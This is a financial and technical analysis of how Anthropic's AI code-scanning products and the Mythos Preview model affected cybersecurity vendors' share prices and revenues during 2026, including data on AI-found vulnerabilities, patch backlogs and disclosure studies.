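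Commentators differed slightly over how exposed CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were. CSIS wrote that these companies faced "no additional exposure". Bank of America's analysts pointed out that both had bought application security companies, CrowdStrike with Bionic and Palo Alto Networks with Bridgecrew, Cider and Dig, and that AI might erode some of what they had bought. But they regarded these products as features of a larger platform, not as the reason customers pay for it. Gizmodo suggested another overlap, with CrowdStrike's AI tool for "network vulnerability assessment", but this example is weaker because such a tool examines the devices on a network, while Claude Code Security reads source code.

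CSIS expected some companies to gain. A scanner that reads code can't easily tell whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the running program, so CSIS thought customers would do more dynamic testing, which attacks a running program to find weaknesses. It named Invicti, StackHawk and Rapid7 as likely to benefit.

The specialist firms that CSIS considered most exposed defended their products. Manoj Nair of Snyk argued that a model can reason about a flaw but can't guarantee that thousands of code repositories follow a customer's rules. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code quality, said that Claude spot-checks code, whereas its own products examine every line and produce evidence an auditor will accept. Both companies compete with Anthropic, but people with less at stake shared some of their concerns. Woodruff warned that the same model would be "both auditor and repair crew", which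 no security team would allow a single employee to be. Zahra Timsah, the head of I-Gentic AI, noted that Anthropic could update the model at any time, so unchanged code that passed a scan on Monday might fail on Tuesday.

These are good reasons for a bank or a hospital to keep a second, independent scanner, but they don't show that it will keep paying the same price for it.

Experts disagreed most about JFrog. Bank of America's note generally defended the sector, but it agreed with Forrester that JFrog was under threat and listed JFrog, GitLab, Checkmarx and Snyk among the companies that would have to prove their value again. CSIS didn't name JFrog as exposed, but it listed software composition analysis, which JFrog's Xray performs, among the affected techniques. By contrast, Raymond James called the fall "excessive", and Sanjit Singh of Morgan Stanley stressed that JFrog protects binaries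 as well as source code. Mitchell (2026), in *JFrog adds Claude Code plugin for security oversight*, reported that JFrog later released a plug-in that brings its controls into Claude Code. This suggests that JFrog saw the two products as complementary.

GitLab had fewer defenders. The company argues that saving code is only one stage on its way to customers, and that merging, updating components, changing infrastructure and auditing all come later. This is a reasonable defence of the platform as a whole, but a weaker one of its built-in scanner, which competes with Anthropic's.

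The disagreement over JFrog is largely about how much of the company's value lay in security. Core security products accounted for only 7% of its 2025 revenue, but MEXC's *JFrog (FROG) Stock Drops 20% After Anthropic’s Claude Code Security Launch* (2026) reports that security made up 16% of the revenue JFrog had under contract but had not yet booked. The contracts indicate that investors had more to lose than the 2025 revenue figure suggests, though losing even 16% of the business would not explain a 25% fall in the shares.

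## Tests of AI vulnerability scanners: what they find and what is left to do

At the launch, Anthropic's main evidence that AI finds flaws other tools miss was its count of more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code. Later results leave little doubt that AI can do this, but finding flaws is now quicker than getting them fixed. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

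### The 500 vulnerabilities

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described the work on 5 February, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. They put the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer where it could run the latest versions of open-source programs. They gave the model ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them.

The team focused on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. These errors are fairly easy to confirm, because the program crashes or a checking tool detects the bad access. Claude removed duplicates from the crashes and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic's researchers then checked each early finding and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the number of findings grew.

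One of the flaws was in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. Fuzzing it and reading the code had found nothing significant, so the model read the history of changes. It found an earlier security fix and looked for other places that still needed the same fix. Another flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, whose code assumed that compressing data always makes it smaller. That is nearly always true, and a fuzzer could run every line of CGIF without hitting a case where it is false.

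These findings differ from the flaws that Anthropic stressed at the launch two weeks later, such as broken access control. The message board's missing ownership check never causes a crash, so the method behind the 500 findings could not easily have confirmed it. The researchers' model could also run the programs it was testing, whereas Anthropic described the product as reading code and re-examining its own findings. The 500 vulnerabilities were therefore good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about the product.

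Outside confirmation soon came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026), had already warned sceptics, "do not bet against LLMs on this".

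It is unclear how many of the original 500 flaws have been fixed, because Anthropic publishes only a combined count for all its models. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave that count on 22 May as 1,596 reported flaws, 97 of which had a known patch. If the count includes the February findings, as Anthropic's description suggests, at most a fifth of those findings had a known patch three and a half months later. Clinton writes that Claude "helped to fix" more than 500 flaws, but the May count doesn't support this. The true number of fixes may be higher than the count shows, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it.

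### Comparisons with older tools

Carlini and colleagues chose projects that fuzzers had already tested for years, so Claude found flaws that fuzzing had missed. They did not report running a static analysis tool on the same code for comparison.

Benchmark scores don't show how well a scanner works on a company's own code. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, which it calls a vulnerability-finding benchmark, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that, for each of 1,507 past flaws, CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw and asks it to make the program crash. A company scanning its own code has no such description. The score also leaves out false alarms, a major customer complaint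 about older scanners.

The closest thing to a comparison of scanners on the same code comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI code scanners before they tried Claude Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This suggests that Anthropic's lead in finding flaws was small, which would make it harder for any company, including Anthropic, to charge a high price for a scanner. But curl is only one program, and an unusually well-audited one. Because the earlier tools also used AI, the result doesn't show that rule-based scanners would have done as well.

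False alarms seem to be less of a problem than with older tools. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the Claude models' findings by November and judged 94.2% of them real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it overstates how many findings were useful. Cloudflare, whose shares fell in February, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, and its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

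Anthropic's own security practices are more informative than any of these figures. Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, describes combining Claude's reviews with static analysis tools, periodic scans of running software, outside penetration tests (attacks a company commissions on itself), a public bug bounty and checks of third-party components. His team estimated that its automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Other companies are unlikely to drop their older scanners soon, given that Anthropic keeps its own despite having the best access to Claude.

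### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a group of large companies access for defensive work, so that they could start securing important systems before comparable models became widely available. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the 12 launch partners, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It added about 150 organisations to the project on 2 June.

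Anthropic reported in its first update on Project Glasswing that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Outsiders could confirm little of the total at first, because companies normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while they prepare a fix. In an early search of public records, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited to Glasswing.

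The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it (building a working attack that uses it). The evidence on exploitation was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Attacks had also become cheap to build. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that each working attack cost roughly $2,000 in one test on Windows.

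Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. This is connected to its ability to build attacks, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real without a person having to check.

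The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a test that matters more to investors worried about CrowdStrike, a simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system, and it plans tests with endpoint detection and real-time response. Until then, the result is a warning about networks without runtime security and provides very little evidence about whether AI makes runtime security products obsolete.

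### What access to Mythos changed

The most careful estimate of Glasswing's effect comes from Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, counted the vulnerabilities disclosed each month by 13 Glasswing companies (the launch partners and IBM) and by 267 Chinese companies, from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of them could have joined. The method, called difference-in-differences, asks how much more the first group's disclosures grew than the second's:

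log(1 + N) = company effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of vulnerabilities a company disclosed in a month. The company effect accounts for permanent differences in size between companies, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all of them. Access equals 1 for a Glasswing company once it has joined and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth in disclosures. Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by roughly 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or about 36 more per company each month on a starting average of 29. When he repeated the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

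A second comparison, against 26 large companies outside China, gives a much smaller β of 0.339, an increase of about 40%, which is only weakly significant by the paper's main measure of error. These companies could use the best public models, so the comparison is closer to measuring what Mythos added to tools that anyone could buy. But it ends in May, because some of them may have gained access in June. Against the Chinese companies, β was only 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access and mostly rose later, so the short period may explain much of the difference.

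Only part of the rise in published flaws is clearly linked to Mythos. The average Glasswing company published 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found before it gained access to Mythos and 32 a month afterwards, which is hard to explain without better tools. But these internal finds account for only about a third of the overall rise. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Some of them may have been using public AI models.

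By the autumn, Anthropic's claim that AI finds more than memory errors was much better supported than it had been by the 500 vulnerabilities. Mosk found that disclosures of what he calls complex weaknesses, such as missing authorisation checks, roughly doubled. This was nearly as large a rise as for flaws that an automatic test can confirm.

He also found the clearest case of AI taking over people's work. Independent researchers who had searched only Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on that code. They stayed in the field and reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China. AI is competing with these researchers, but the finding is little evidence of how it affects companies that watch networks or check logins.

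The Glasswing companies disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because total disclosures rose by two-thirds or more. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, but they are no evidence that customers had less need for runtime products in the summer of 2026.

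The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the companies, which were larger than the Chinese ones and disclosed flaws under different rules. Mosk observed only the flaws that companies published and could not see whether users installed the patches.

### Where the work piles up

A flaw stops being dangerous only after someone has confirmed it, someone has written a patch, and the people running the software have installed it. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these stages on a dashboard that covers the flaws its models have found in open-source projects. On 2 November it stood as follows:

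| Stage | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 | — |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | — |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Anthropic reported 1,862 findings after an outside firm had reviewed them and sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that review, so the reported findings are not simply a subset of the confirmed ones. About 28,000 other candidates remained unreported.

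The first bottleneck is confirming that findings are real. In early October, Anthropic counted over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November there were up to 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews. Reviewers also can't rely on the model's severity ratings alone. As of May, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that rating for 1,094 (62%), judged 493 to be real but less serious, and found that 165 were not real.

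Patching is the second bottleneck, and it got worse between 22 May and 2 November. Reported flaws rose by almost 3,500 and known patches by 532, so the number of flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this probably understates the time needed, because the average presumably excludes flaws still waiting for a patch. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

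Maintainers already knew about some of these flaws when they received the reports. VulnCheck found that some had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and that the startup AISLE had been first to find and fix one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Several AI scanners searching the same popular projects will keep producing duplicate reports, and maintainers have to read them all.

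Companies fix their own code faster than open-source projects do, because they control it and can assign someone to the work. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of the Claude Security beta, over three times as many as the open-source programme recorded in a year. Mosk also found no slowdown at large vendors. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running programme, his estimates rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the time Glasswing companies took to deliver a fix. This finding covers only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed. His main estimate is about 470 extra disclosures a month, but the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, so many may still be waiting to be fixed or disclosed.

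Nobody has comparable figures for the last stage, installing patches. Axios reports that most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched. It attributes the delay to security teams needing to test each update and often having to take systems offline to install it. Each new patch adds to this work, and Tenable's and JFrog's products do part of it.

Anthropic (2026) said in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding vulnerabilities was "easier than ever". The company launched a free scanning service for open-source projects that ask to join, and a programme that supplies models, engineers and threat research to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

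### From Claude Code Security to Claude Security

Hundreds of organisations had tried the preview by 30 April, when Anthropic replaced it with the Claude Security beta. The company promised access for its Team and Max plans "soon", but in early December the full product was still in beta and open only to Enterprise customers. Other users of Claude Code can install a plug-in that scans code using the models available in their own accounts.

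Two later changes strengthened the product. In August, Anthropic let enterprise security teams scan with Mythos 5, on condition that people review the results, according to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026). A new version followed on 21 October. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it scans continuously and marks a finding as fixed when the repair appears in the code. The old version stopped working on 23 November.

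KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that thousands of organisations had used Claude Security to find more than a million vulnerabilities since April. The figure doesn't show how many were repaired, and the open-source figures show that this number can be much lower.

Price matters to Forrester's bundling argument because subscribers don't get the scanner free. Anthropic charges no separate platform fee but bills each scan by the amount of text the model processes. To attract customers, it offered eligible organisations credits of up to $25,000 a month for two months, ending on 31 December 2026. Without credits, an organisation that used that much every month would pay $300,000 a year, more than the $200,000 scanner in the earlier example of bundling. Many will use far less, but they would still have to pay for either scanner, and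 Anthropic's bill grows with the amount of code.

Some customers can't easily switch at any price. Claude Security doesn't support customer-managed encryption keys or zero data retention, though companies that need zero data retention can use the plug-in. The terms still forbid scanning code licensed from third parties.

Anthropic has mostly been a supplier to the security vendors. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Microsoft, Wiz and TrendAI are among the companies building Opus 4.7 into their products. Consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte help customers use Claude for vulnerability management and incident response. A supplier can become a competitor. In one small sign of what that might look like, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But nine months after the launch, Claude Security was still a tool for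 finding and fixing flaws in code, and it could not block an attack on a laptop or a suspicious login.

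## Later share prices and company accounts

Security shares as a group fell further, reaching their low in April after Anthropic disclosed how well Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws. By the end of September they had more than doubled from that low. Over the same months, CrowdStrike and JFrog sold more than before, and GitLab grew at about the same rate as before.

### From February to the April low

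JFrog, which had fallen furthest, rebounded quickly. It closed at $41.56 on 26 February, recovering 44% of its two-day loss, according to Stock Alarm's daily prices. Strnad (2026), in *Why JFrog (FROG) Stock Is Trading Up Today*, attributed that morning's rise to remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had dismissed fears that AI would reduce the market for business software. Zscaler and CrowdStrike also rose. Huang's remarks contained no news about any security company's sales, so the rebound seems to have depended on investors' mood as much as the fall had.

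JFrog's shares recovered their whole loss in six weeks, closing at $50.61 on 2 April, compared with $50.29 the day before the launch.

Privette, who writes about the security industry, tracks a basket of the 13 largest listed security companies. The basket fell 19.8% between 2 January and the end of March, compared with 4.8% for the S&P 500. Security shares had been falling since January, so part of that loss came before Claude Code Security launched. Another part came in late March, when reports that Anthropic was testing a powerful new model set off more selling. JFrog lost 7.6% on 27 March but regained it within two trading days.

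Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. JFrog opened about 5% higher the next morning but closed 4.9% down. It kept falling until 15 April, when it closed at $42.87. Privette calls that period "Bloody Cyber Week" and estimates that the sector lost close to $30 billion in market value. The basket's low for the month was 25.6% below its January level.

The April sell-off is better remembered than February's, but it was smaller in some respects. In February, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and JFrog together lost about $30 billion in two days. JFrog fell 12.7% between 7 and 15 April, less than half its February loss, although Mythos was much stronger evidence of what AI could do than Claude Code Security, a code scanner in limited preview. More than three-quarters of the basket's loss at its April low had occurred by the end of March. Investors may have reacted less to Mythos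 because they had already marked the shares down in expectation of something like it.

### How the basket is weighted

Privette's figures need some care because the basket starts with the same number of shares in each company, not the same amount of money, so companies with higher share prices count for more. For example, a basket with one share at $400 and one at $40 gains 91% if the first share doubles but 9% if the second does, even if the second company is worth more in total.

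Share splits don't change the companies' weights in the basket. When CrowdStrike replaced each of its shares with four, the basket held four times as many of them, so CrowdStrike kept the weight set by its January price.

| Date in 2026 | Basket since 2 January (%) | S&P 500 since 2 January (%) | Basket value (2 January = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of March | −19.8 | −4.8 | 80.2 |
| April low | −25.6 | — | 74.4 |
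| End of September | +74.0 | +11.6 | 174.0 |
| 2 November | +64.4 | +10.0 | 164.4 |

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks accounted for 47.4 of the 64.4 percentage points the basket gained by 2 November, and the other eleven companies accounted for 17.0. The average gain of those eleven depends on how much of the basket they made up at the start. If it was two-thirds, for example, they gained about 25% on average, which would still be well ahead of the S&P 500 but far below 64.4%. Even then, the shares of several could have risen little or fallen.

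### The recovery, and the fall in October

By the middle of the year the basket was back above its January level, having gained more than a third from its low in about eleven weeks. JFrog rose above its pre-launch price in early May and stayed above it. The shares jumped 23.7% on 8 May, probably because of the company's first-quarter results, in which cloud revenue grew 50%.

Quarterly results also caused the later jumps. JFrog's shares rose 13.2% after it reported its second quarter on 6 August, according to StockStory's *JFrog (NASDAQ:FROG) Reports Strong Q2 CY2026, Stock Jumps 13.2%* (2026). At the end of that month, CrowdStrike reported its best quarter up to then, which raised its own shares and those of the rest of the sector, according to Ehsan's *CrowdStrike Just Lit a Fire Under Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026). The rises in May, August and November followed security vendors' sales figures,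 whereas the falls in February and April had followed an AI company's announcements, which contained no information about those sales.

September fits this pattern less well. The basket ended the month at its highest quarter-end level, and the rally coincided with prominent public warnings about the safety of AI. The timing is weak evidence that the warnings caused the rally, for the same reason that timing was weak evidence in February, although a frightened public might spend more on security.

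The shares lost some of their gain in October. CrowdStrike stood at $278.86 on Google's share page in the first days of the month, more than three times its price after the February fall, adjusted for the split. By 20 November it had fallen 18%, to about $229. JFrog fell 28.3% between its August peak and 5 November, then rose 35.3% in one day after publishing its third-quarter results, according to Globes' *JFrog stock jumps to new record after Q3 results* (2026). These figures contradict the headline, because they put the share price of $101 about 3% below the August peak (0.717 × 1.353 = 0.970). JFrog passed that peak later in November.

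When a security company's share price moves by a third in a day on good results, investors are very unsure of the company's value and could be pricing it too high or too low. JFrog's shares fell almost as much between August and early November as they did in February, and it did not take a new code-scanning product from an AI company to cause the earlier fall.

### How far each company has come

The next table compares the latest prices with those before the launch and after the three days of trading that followed it. CrowdStrike's February prices are divided by four to allow for the split.

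| Company | Close on 19 Feb | Close on 24 Feb | Latest price | Since 19 Feb | Since 24 Feb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palo Alto Networks | $151.00 | $141.67 | $362.10 (19 Nov) | +140% | +156% |
| JFrog | $50.29 | $37.19 | $111.52 (27 Nov) | +122% | +200% |
| CrowdStrike | $105.54 | $87.56 | about $217 (1 Dec) | +106% | +148% |
| Zscaler | — | — | before the November takeover bid | about +20% | about +35% |

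Palo Alto Networks' share price comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026), JFrog's from Fusion Media's *JFrog Ltd (FROG)*, and CrowdStrike's from the German article *CrowdStrike meldet starkes Quartal* (2026). The S&P 500 stood at about 7,319 in early December, 6.7% above its close on 19 February, so the wider market explains very little of these gains.

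The figures for Zscaler are rough. Its losses in February imply that the company was worth about $27 billion before the launch. CrowdStrike's offer in November valued it at $43.9 billion, a 34% premium, so it was worth about $33 billion without the premium. The offer probably counts shares promised to employees that the February figure leaves out, in which case Zscaler's shareholders had gained less than the roughly 20% these figures imply. Zscaler and CrowdStrike had fallen by similar amounts in February, and neither sold anything that a code scanner replaces. Claude Code Security therefore cannot explain why CrowdStrike had doubled nine months later while Zscaler had not risen by much more than the market.

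GitLab's shares took much longer to recover than JFrog's. They were at $21.42 on 17 April, according to Google Finance. On 3 June they fell almost 6% to $31.82, which was 32% lower than a year earlier, according to Stoculator's *GitLab Inc. (GTLB) NASDAQ*. By then JFrog had more than doubled from its February low. GitLab caught up over the summer, reaching $55.09 on 9 October and $55.33 on 4 December, according to the data page *Gitlab Inc (GTLB)*. The December price is almost three times its lowest of the past year, $18.73.

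So shares in GitLab, the company with a competing scanner, did do worse in the spring. But GitLab also charges per developer, so investors may have worried more about AI reducing the number of developers than about a rival scanner, and we can't tell from the share price which worry mattered more.

Analysts who defended the shares in February still underestimated how far they would rise. JPMorgan called the fall in CrowdStrike overdone but cut its target to $472, or $118 adjusted for the later share split. At the start of December, the shares were 84% above that target. By early October, the average target of 37 analysts had risen to $249.88, but the share price had risen faster, leaving the average target 10% below it.

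### CrowdStrike's accounts

If AI companies were taking business from security vendors, the loss should eventually appear in the vendors' accounts. Three figures are useful for tracking this at a company that sells subscriptions. Annual recurring revenue is what its current contracts would bring in over a year. Net new recurring revenue is the change in that figure during a quarter, which is the amount added by new and expanding customers minus the amount lost when customers cancel or cut back. Net dollar retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, so it falls when customers leave or demand discounts.

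CrowdStrike's results for August to October 2026 show no sign of displacement. secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing with the US stock market regulator, reports revenue of $1.58 billion, up 28% on a year earlier, and recurring revenue of $6.26 billion, up 27%. Net new recurring revenue rose 58% to $419.2 million, which implies about $265 million in the same quarter of 2025. The company raised its forecast for annual growth in net new recurring revenue by more than ten percentage points, to 45%.

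Net new recurring revenue is the most informative of these numbers, because most of the revenue in any quarter comes from contracts signed long before. Customers who signed in the autumn of 2026 bought more even though they knew about Claude Code Security, Mythos and the argument that AI would make security vendors unnecessary.

24/7 Wall St. reports that CrowdStrike's growth in recurring revenue had sped up for five quarters in a row. The first of these ended in October 2025, four months before the launch. Growth was therefore already accelerating when investors sold the shares, so AI-driven demand after February can't fully explain the acceleration.

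CrowdStrike's explanation is that customers were consolidating on its platform through Falcon Flex contracts, in which a customer commits to a total amount and can spend it on any of the company's products. This resembles the bundling that Forrester predicted in February, except that the platform was CrowdStrike's. Forrester's prediction may have been right about what would happen to small vendors but wrong about who would benefit.

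In February, John DiFucci of Guggenheim could not find the benefits of AI in security companies' results. CrowdStrike's results now show a modest benefit. Falcon Guardian, its product for securing companies' AI agents, passed $100 million in recurring revenue in its first year. That is 1.6% of CrowdStrike's total recurring revenue and roughly a thirteenth of the recurring revenue the company added over the year.

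George Kurtz also credits the attackers. He said in early December that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracks are now AI-assisted and called the threat the worst of his career (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). That share depends heavily on what counts as AI-assisted. An attacker who has a chatbot correct the grammar of a fraudulent email is using AI assistance, though the email would have worked almost as well without it. Still, the sales are real, and security companies don't need a precise figure to sell software to a worried board.

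### JFrog's accounts

JFrog is the better test because its business is closer to what Anthropic launched. It responded to the fall with the technical post on binaries discussed earlier and a $300 million share buyback. At the 23 February price, that would have bought about 7% of the company. A buyback shows that managers think the shares are cheap, or want others to think so, but it provides no evidence about customers.

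*What JFrog (FROG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Rich, 2026) gives most of the sales figures below. The second-quarter figures come from StockStory and Fusion Media.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | about $154 million | $163.8 million | $179.2 million |
| Growth in revenue on a year earlier | — | 28.7% | 31% |
| Growth in cloud revenue | 50% | 53% | 60% |
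| Growth in revenue from software customers run themselves | — | 9% | 6% |
| Net dollar retention | — | 121% | 124% |
| Forecast revenue for 2026, midpoint | $630 million | $650 million | $681 million |

JFrog's net dollar retention rose from 118% to 124% in a year. At 124%, existing customers were spending 24% more than a year earlier, after cancellations and discounts. JFrog averages the figure over four quarters, one of which came before the launch, so the most recent quarters were probably above the average. If many customers had begun to drop JFrog's security add-ons, the figure should have fallen, unless they were also spending much more on storage.

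JFrog also raised its forecast for 2026 twice. In May the forecast implied growth of 18% over 2025, and by November it implied 28%. JFrog leaves its largest potential deals and any usage above customers' minimum commitments out of its forecasts, so some upward revision is likely every year, but an increase of ten percentage points is more than this caution usually explains.

JFrog's contracted future revenue rose 60% in a year to $812 million, almost twice as fast as its sales. One multi-year agreement with a telecommunications company, worth $76 million, may account for up to a quarter of the increase. The number of customers paying more than $1 million a year rose from 71 to 112.

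JFrog's chief executive, Shlomi Ben Haim, attributes the growth to the extra binaries that AI tools produce, much as William Blair had predicted. This is plausible, but JFrog hasn't published the figures that would confirm it. When an analyst asked whether storage for AI-related files was growing faster than storage for ordinary software, Ben Haim said the company was tracking this but wasn't ready to release the data.

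More importantly, JFrog does not report quarterly revenue for its security products, the only part of its business that Claude Code Security competed with. Ben Haim said the company would give the 2026 figure at the end of the year. A company growing at 31% could lose half of a product line that brings in 7% of its revenue and still report growth of more than 25%. The executives described healthy demand for security and singled out Curation, which blocks dangerous packages before a developer can download them. Claude Code Security did not do this, so strong sales of Curation support BTIG's point about checking the ingredients but do not show how well JFrog's source code scanner sold.

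JFrog's second-quarter earnings call covered a previously unknown vulnerability in its software that OpenAI had found using AI. JFrog said that nobody had breached its cloud service, and its shares still rose after the results.

### GitLab, private vendors and budgets

GitLab's revenue grew 23.2% in the quarter that ended in January, just before the launch, according to Google Finance. Over the latest twelve months reported before December, about half of which came after the launch, it grew 23.0% to $1.06 billion, according to Stock Analysis' *GitLab Inc. (GTLB)*. Growth has barely changed, whereas it sped up at JFrog and CrowdStrike. As with JFrog, the total does not show how much revenue comes from the scanner, which customers buy as part of a larger subscription.

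The four private code-scanning specialists that CSIS thought most exposed did not publish quarterly accounts, as CrowdStrike and JFrog must. The argument that AI would displace code scanners could therefore be right, and these firms could be losing customers, without this showing in any share price or public filing discussed here. The strong results come from companies that the better-informed sceptics had never expected to suffer much.

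Evidence on how buyers spend their budgets is also indirect. Sales at CrowdStrike and JFrog are consistent with the Jefferies survey, in which no chief information officer expected to take money from the security budget to pay for AI. Ed Grabscheid, JFrog's finance chief, described a healthy purchasing environment for security products. But total spending can grow even if buyers shift money between suppliers, as Forrester expected. Measuring that shift would require data on how much customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI for security work, and how much less they pay for their existing scanners.

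Privette thinks investors misread the situation in April, because AI companies were creating work for security vendors by finding so many flaws that need fixing and producing so much new software to protect. The backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source projects supports the point about flaws, but the argument is less convincing as an explanation of the share prices. If the work of fixing flaws had driven the rally, companies that help customers find and install patches should have gained the most. The largest gains went instead to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which mainly stop attacks.

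### The purchase of Zscaler

On 23 November, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) describes it as the largest cybersecurity acquisition on record. According to Inquisitr's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler in about $43.9 billion stock deal* (2026), Zscaler shareholders will receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each Zscaler share, worth $260.41 at the previous Friday's close, and will hold about 15.9% of the combined company. Regulators and shareholders still have to approve the deal.

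CrowdStrike said that its software on customers' machines and Zscaler's position in their network traffic were the two most important points of control. It also plans to merge the two companies' data and use it to train its own security models. In February, Bank of America and Nikesh Arora had claimed that control and data gave established vendors an advantage, and CrowdStrike is now paying a great deal for more of both. CrowdStrike also said that both companies have "best-in-class" customer retention, but gave no figures.

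The Bull's *CrowdStrike Shares Down Big On Zscaler Acquisition* (2026) reported an initial fall of 7.78%, to $211.60, before trading opened. At that price, CrowdStrike's shareholders had lost about $18 billion, as much as in the two days after Anthropic's launch. The percentage was smaller because the company had more than doubled in value. CrowdStrike was paying for Zscaler in shares, so the fall also reduced the value of its offer, which at $217 a share was worth about $41.5 billion rather than $43.9 billion. In such deals, some traders sell the buyer's shares and buy the target's to profit from the gap between them. CrowdStrike's existing owners will also have a smaller share of the combined company. The fall therefore reflects the price and terms of one purchase, and doesn't show that investors had changed their minds again about AI.

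### How much of the gain is growth

JFrog's value rose from about $6.0 billion before the launch to $13.9 billion at the end of November. Its annual revenue rose from $531.8 million in 2025 to an expected $681 million in 2026. At the February multiple of about 11 times revenue, JFrog would be worth $7.7 billion on its expected 2026 revenue. Higher revenue therefore accounts for about $1.7 billion of the gain, and the rise in the multiple to about 20 accounts for the other $6.2 billion.

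CrowdStrike is a less exact example of the same pattern. Its market value more than doubled while its sales grew by 28%. Investors have become much more optimistic about the years after 2026, but no accounts yet cover those years. The German article on CrowdStrike's results cites the high valuation and doubts about profit margins as reasons to avoid the shares at $217, despite the strong quarter.

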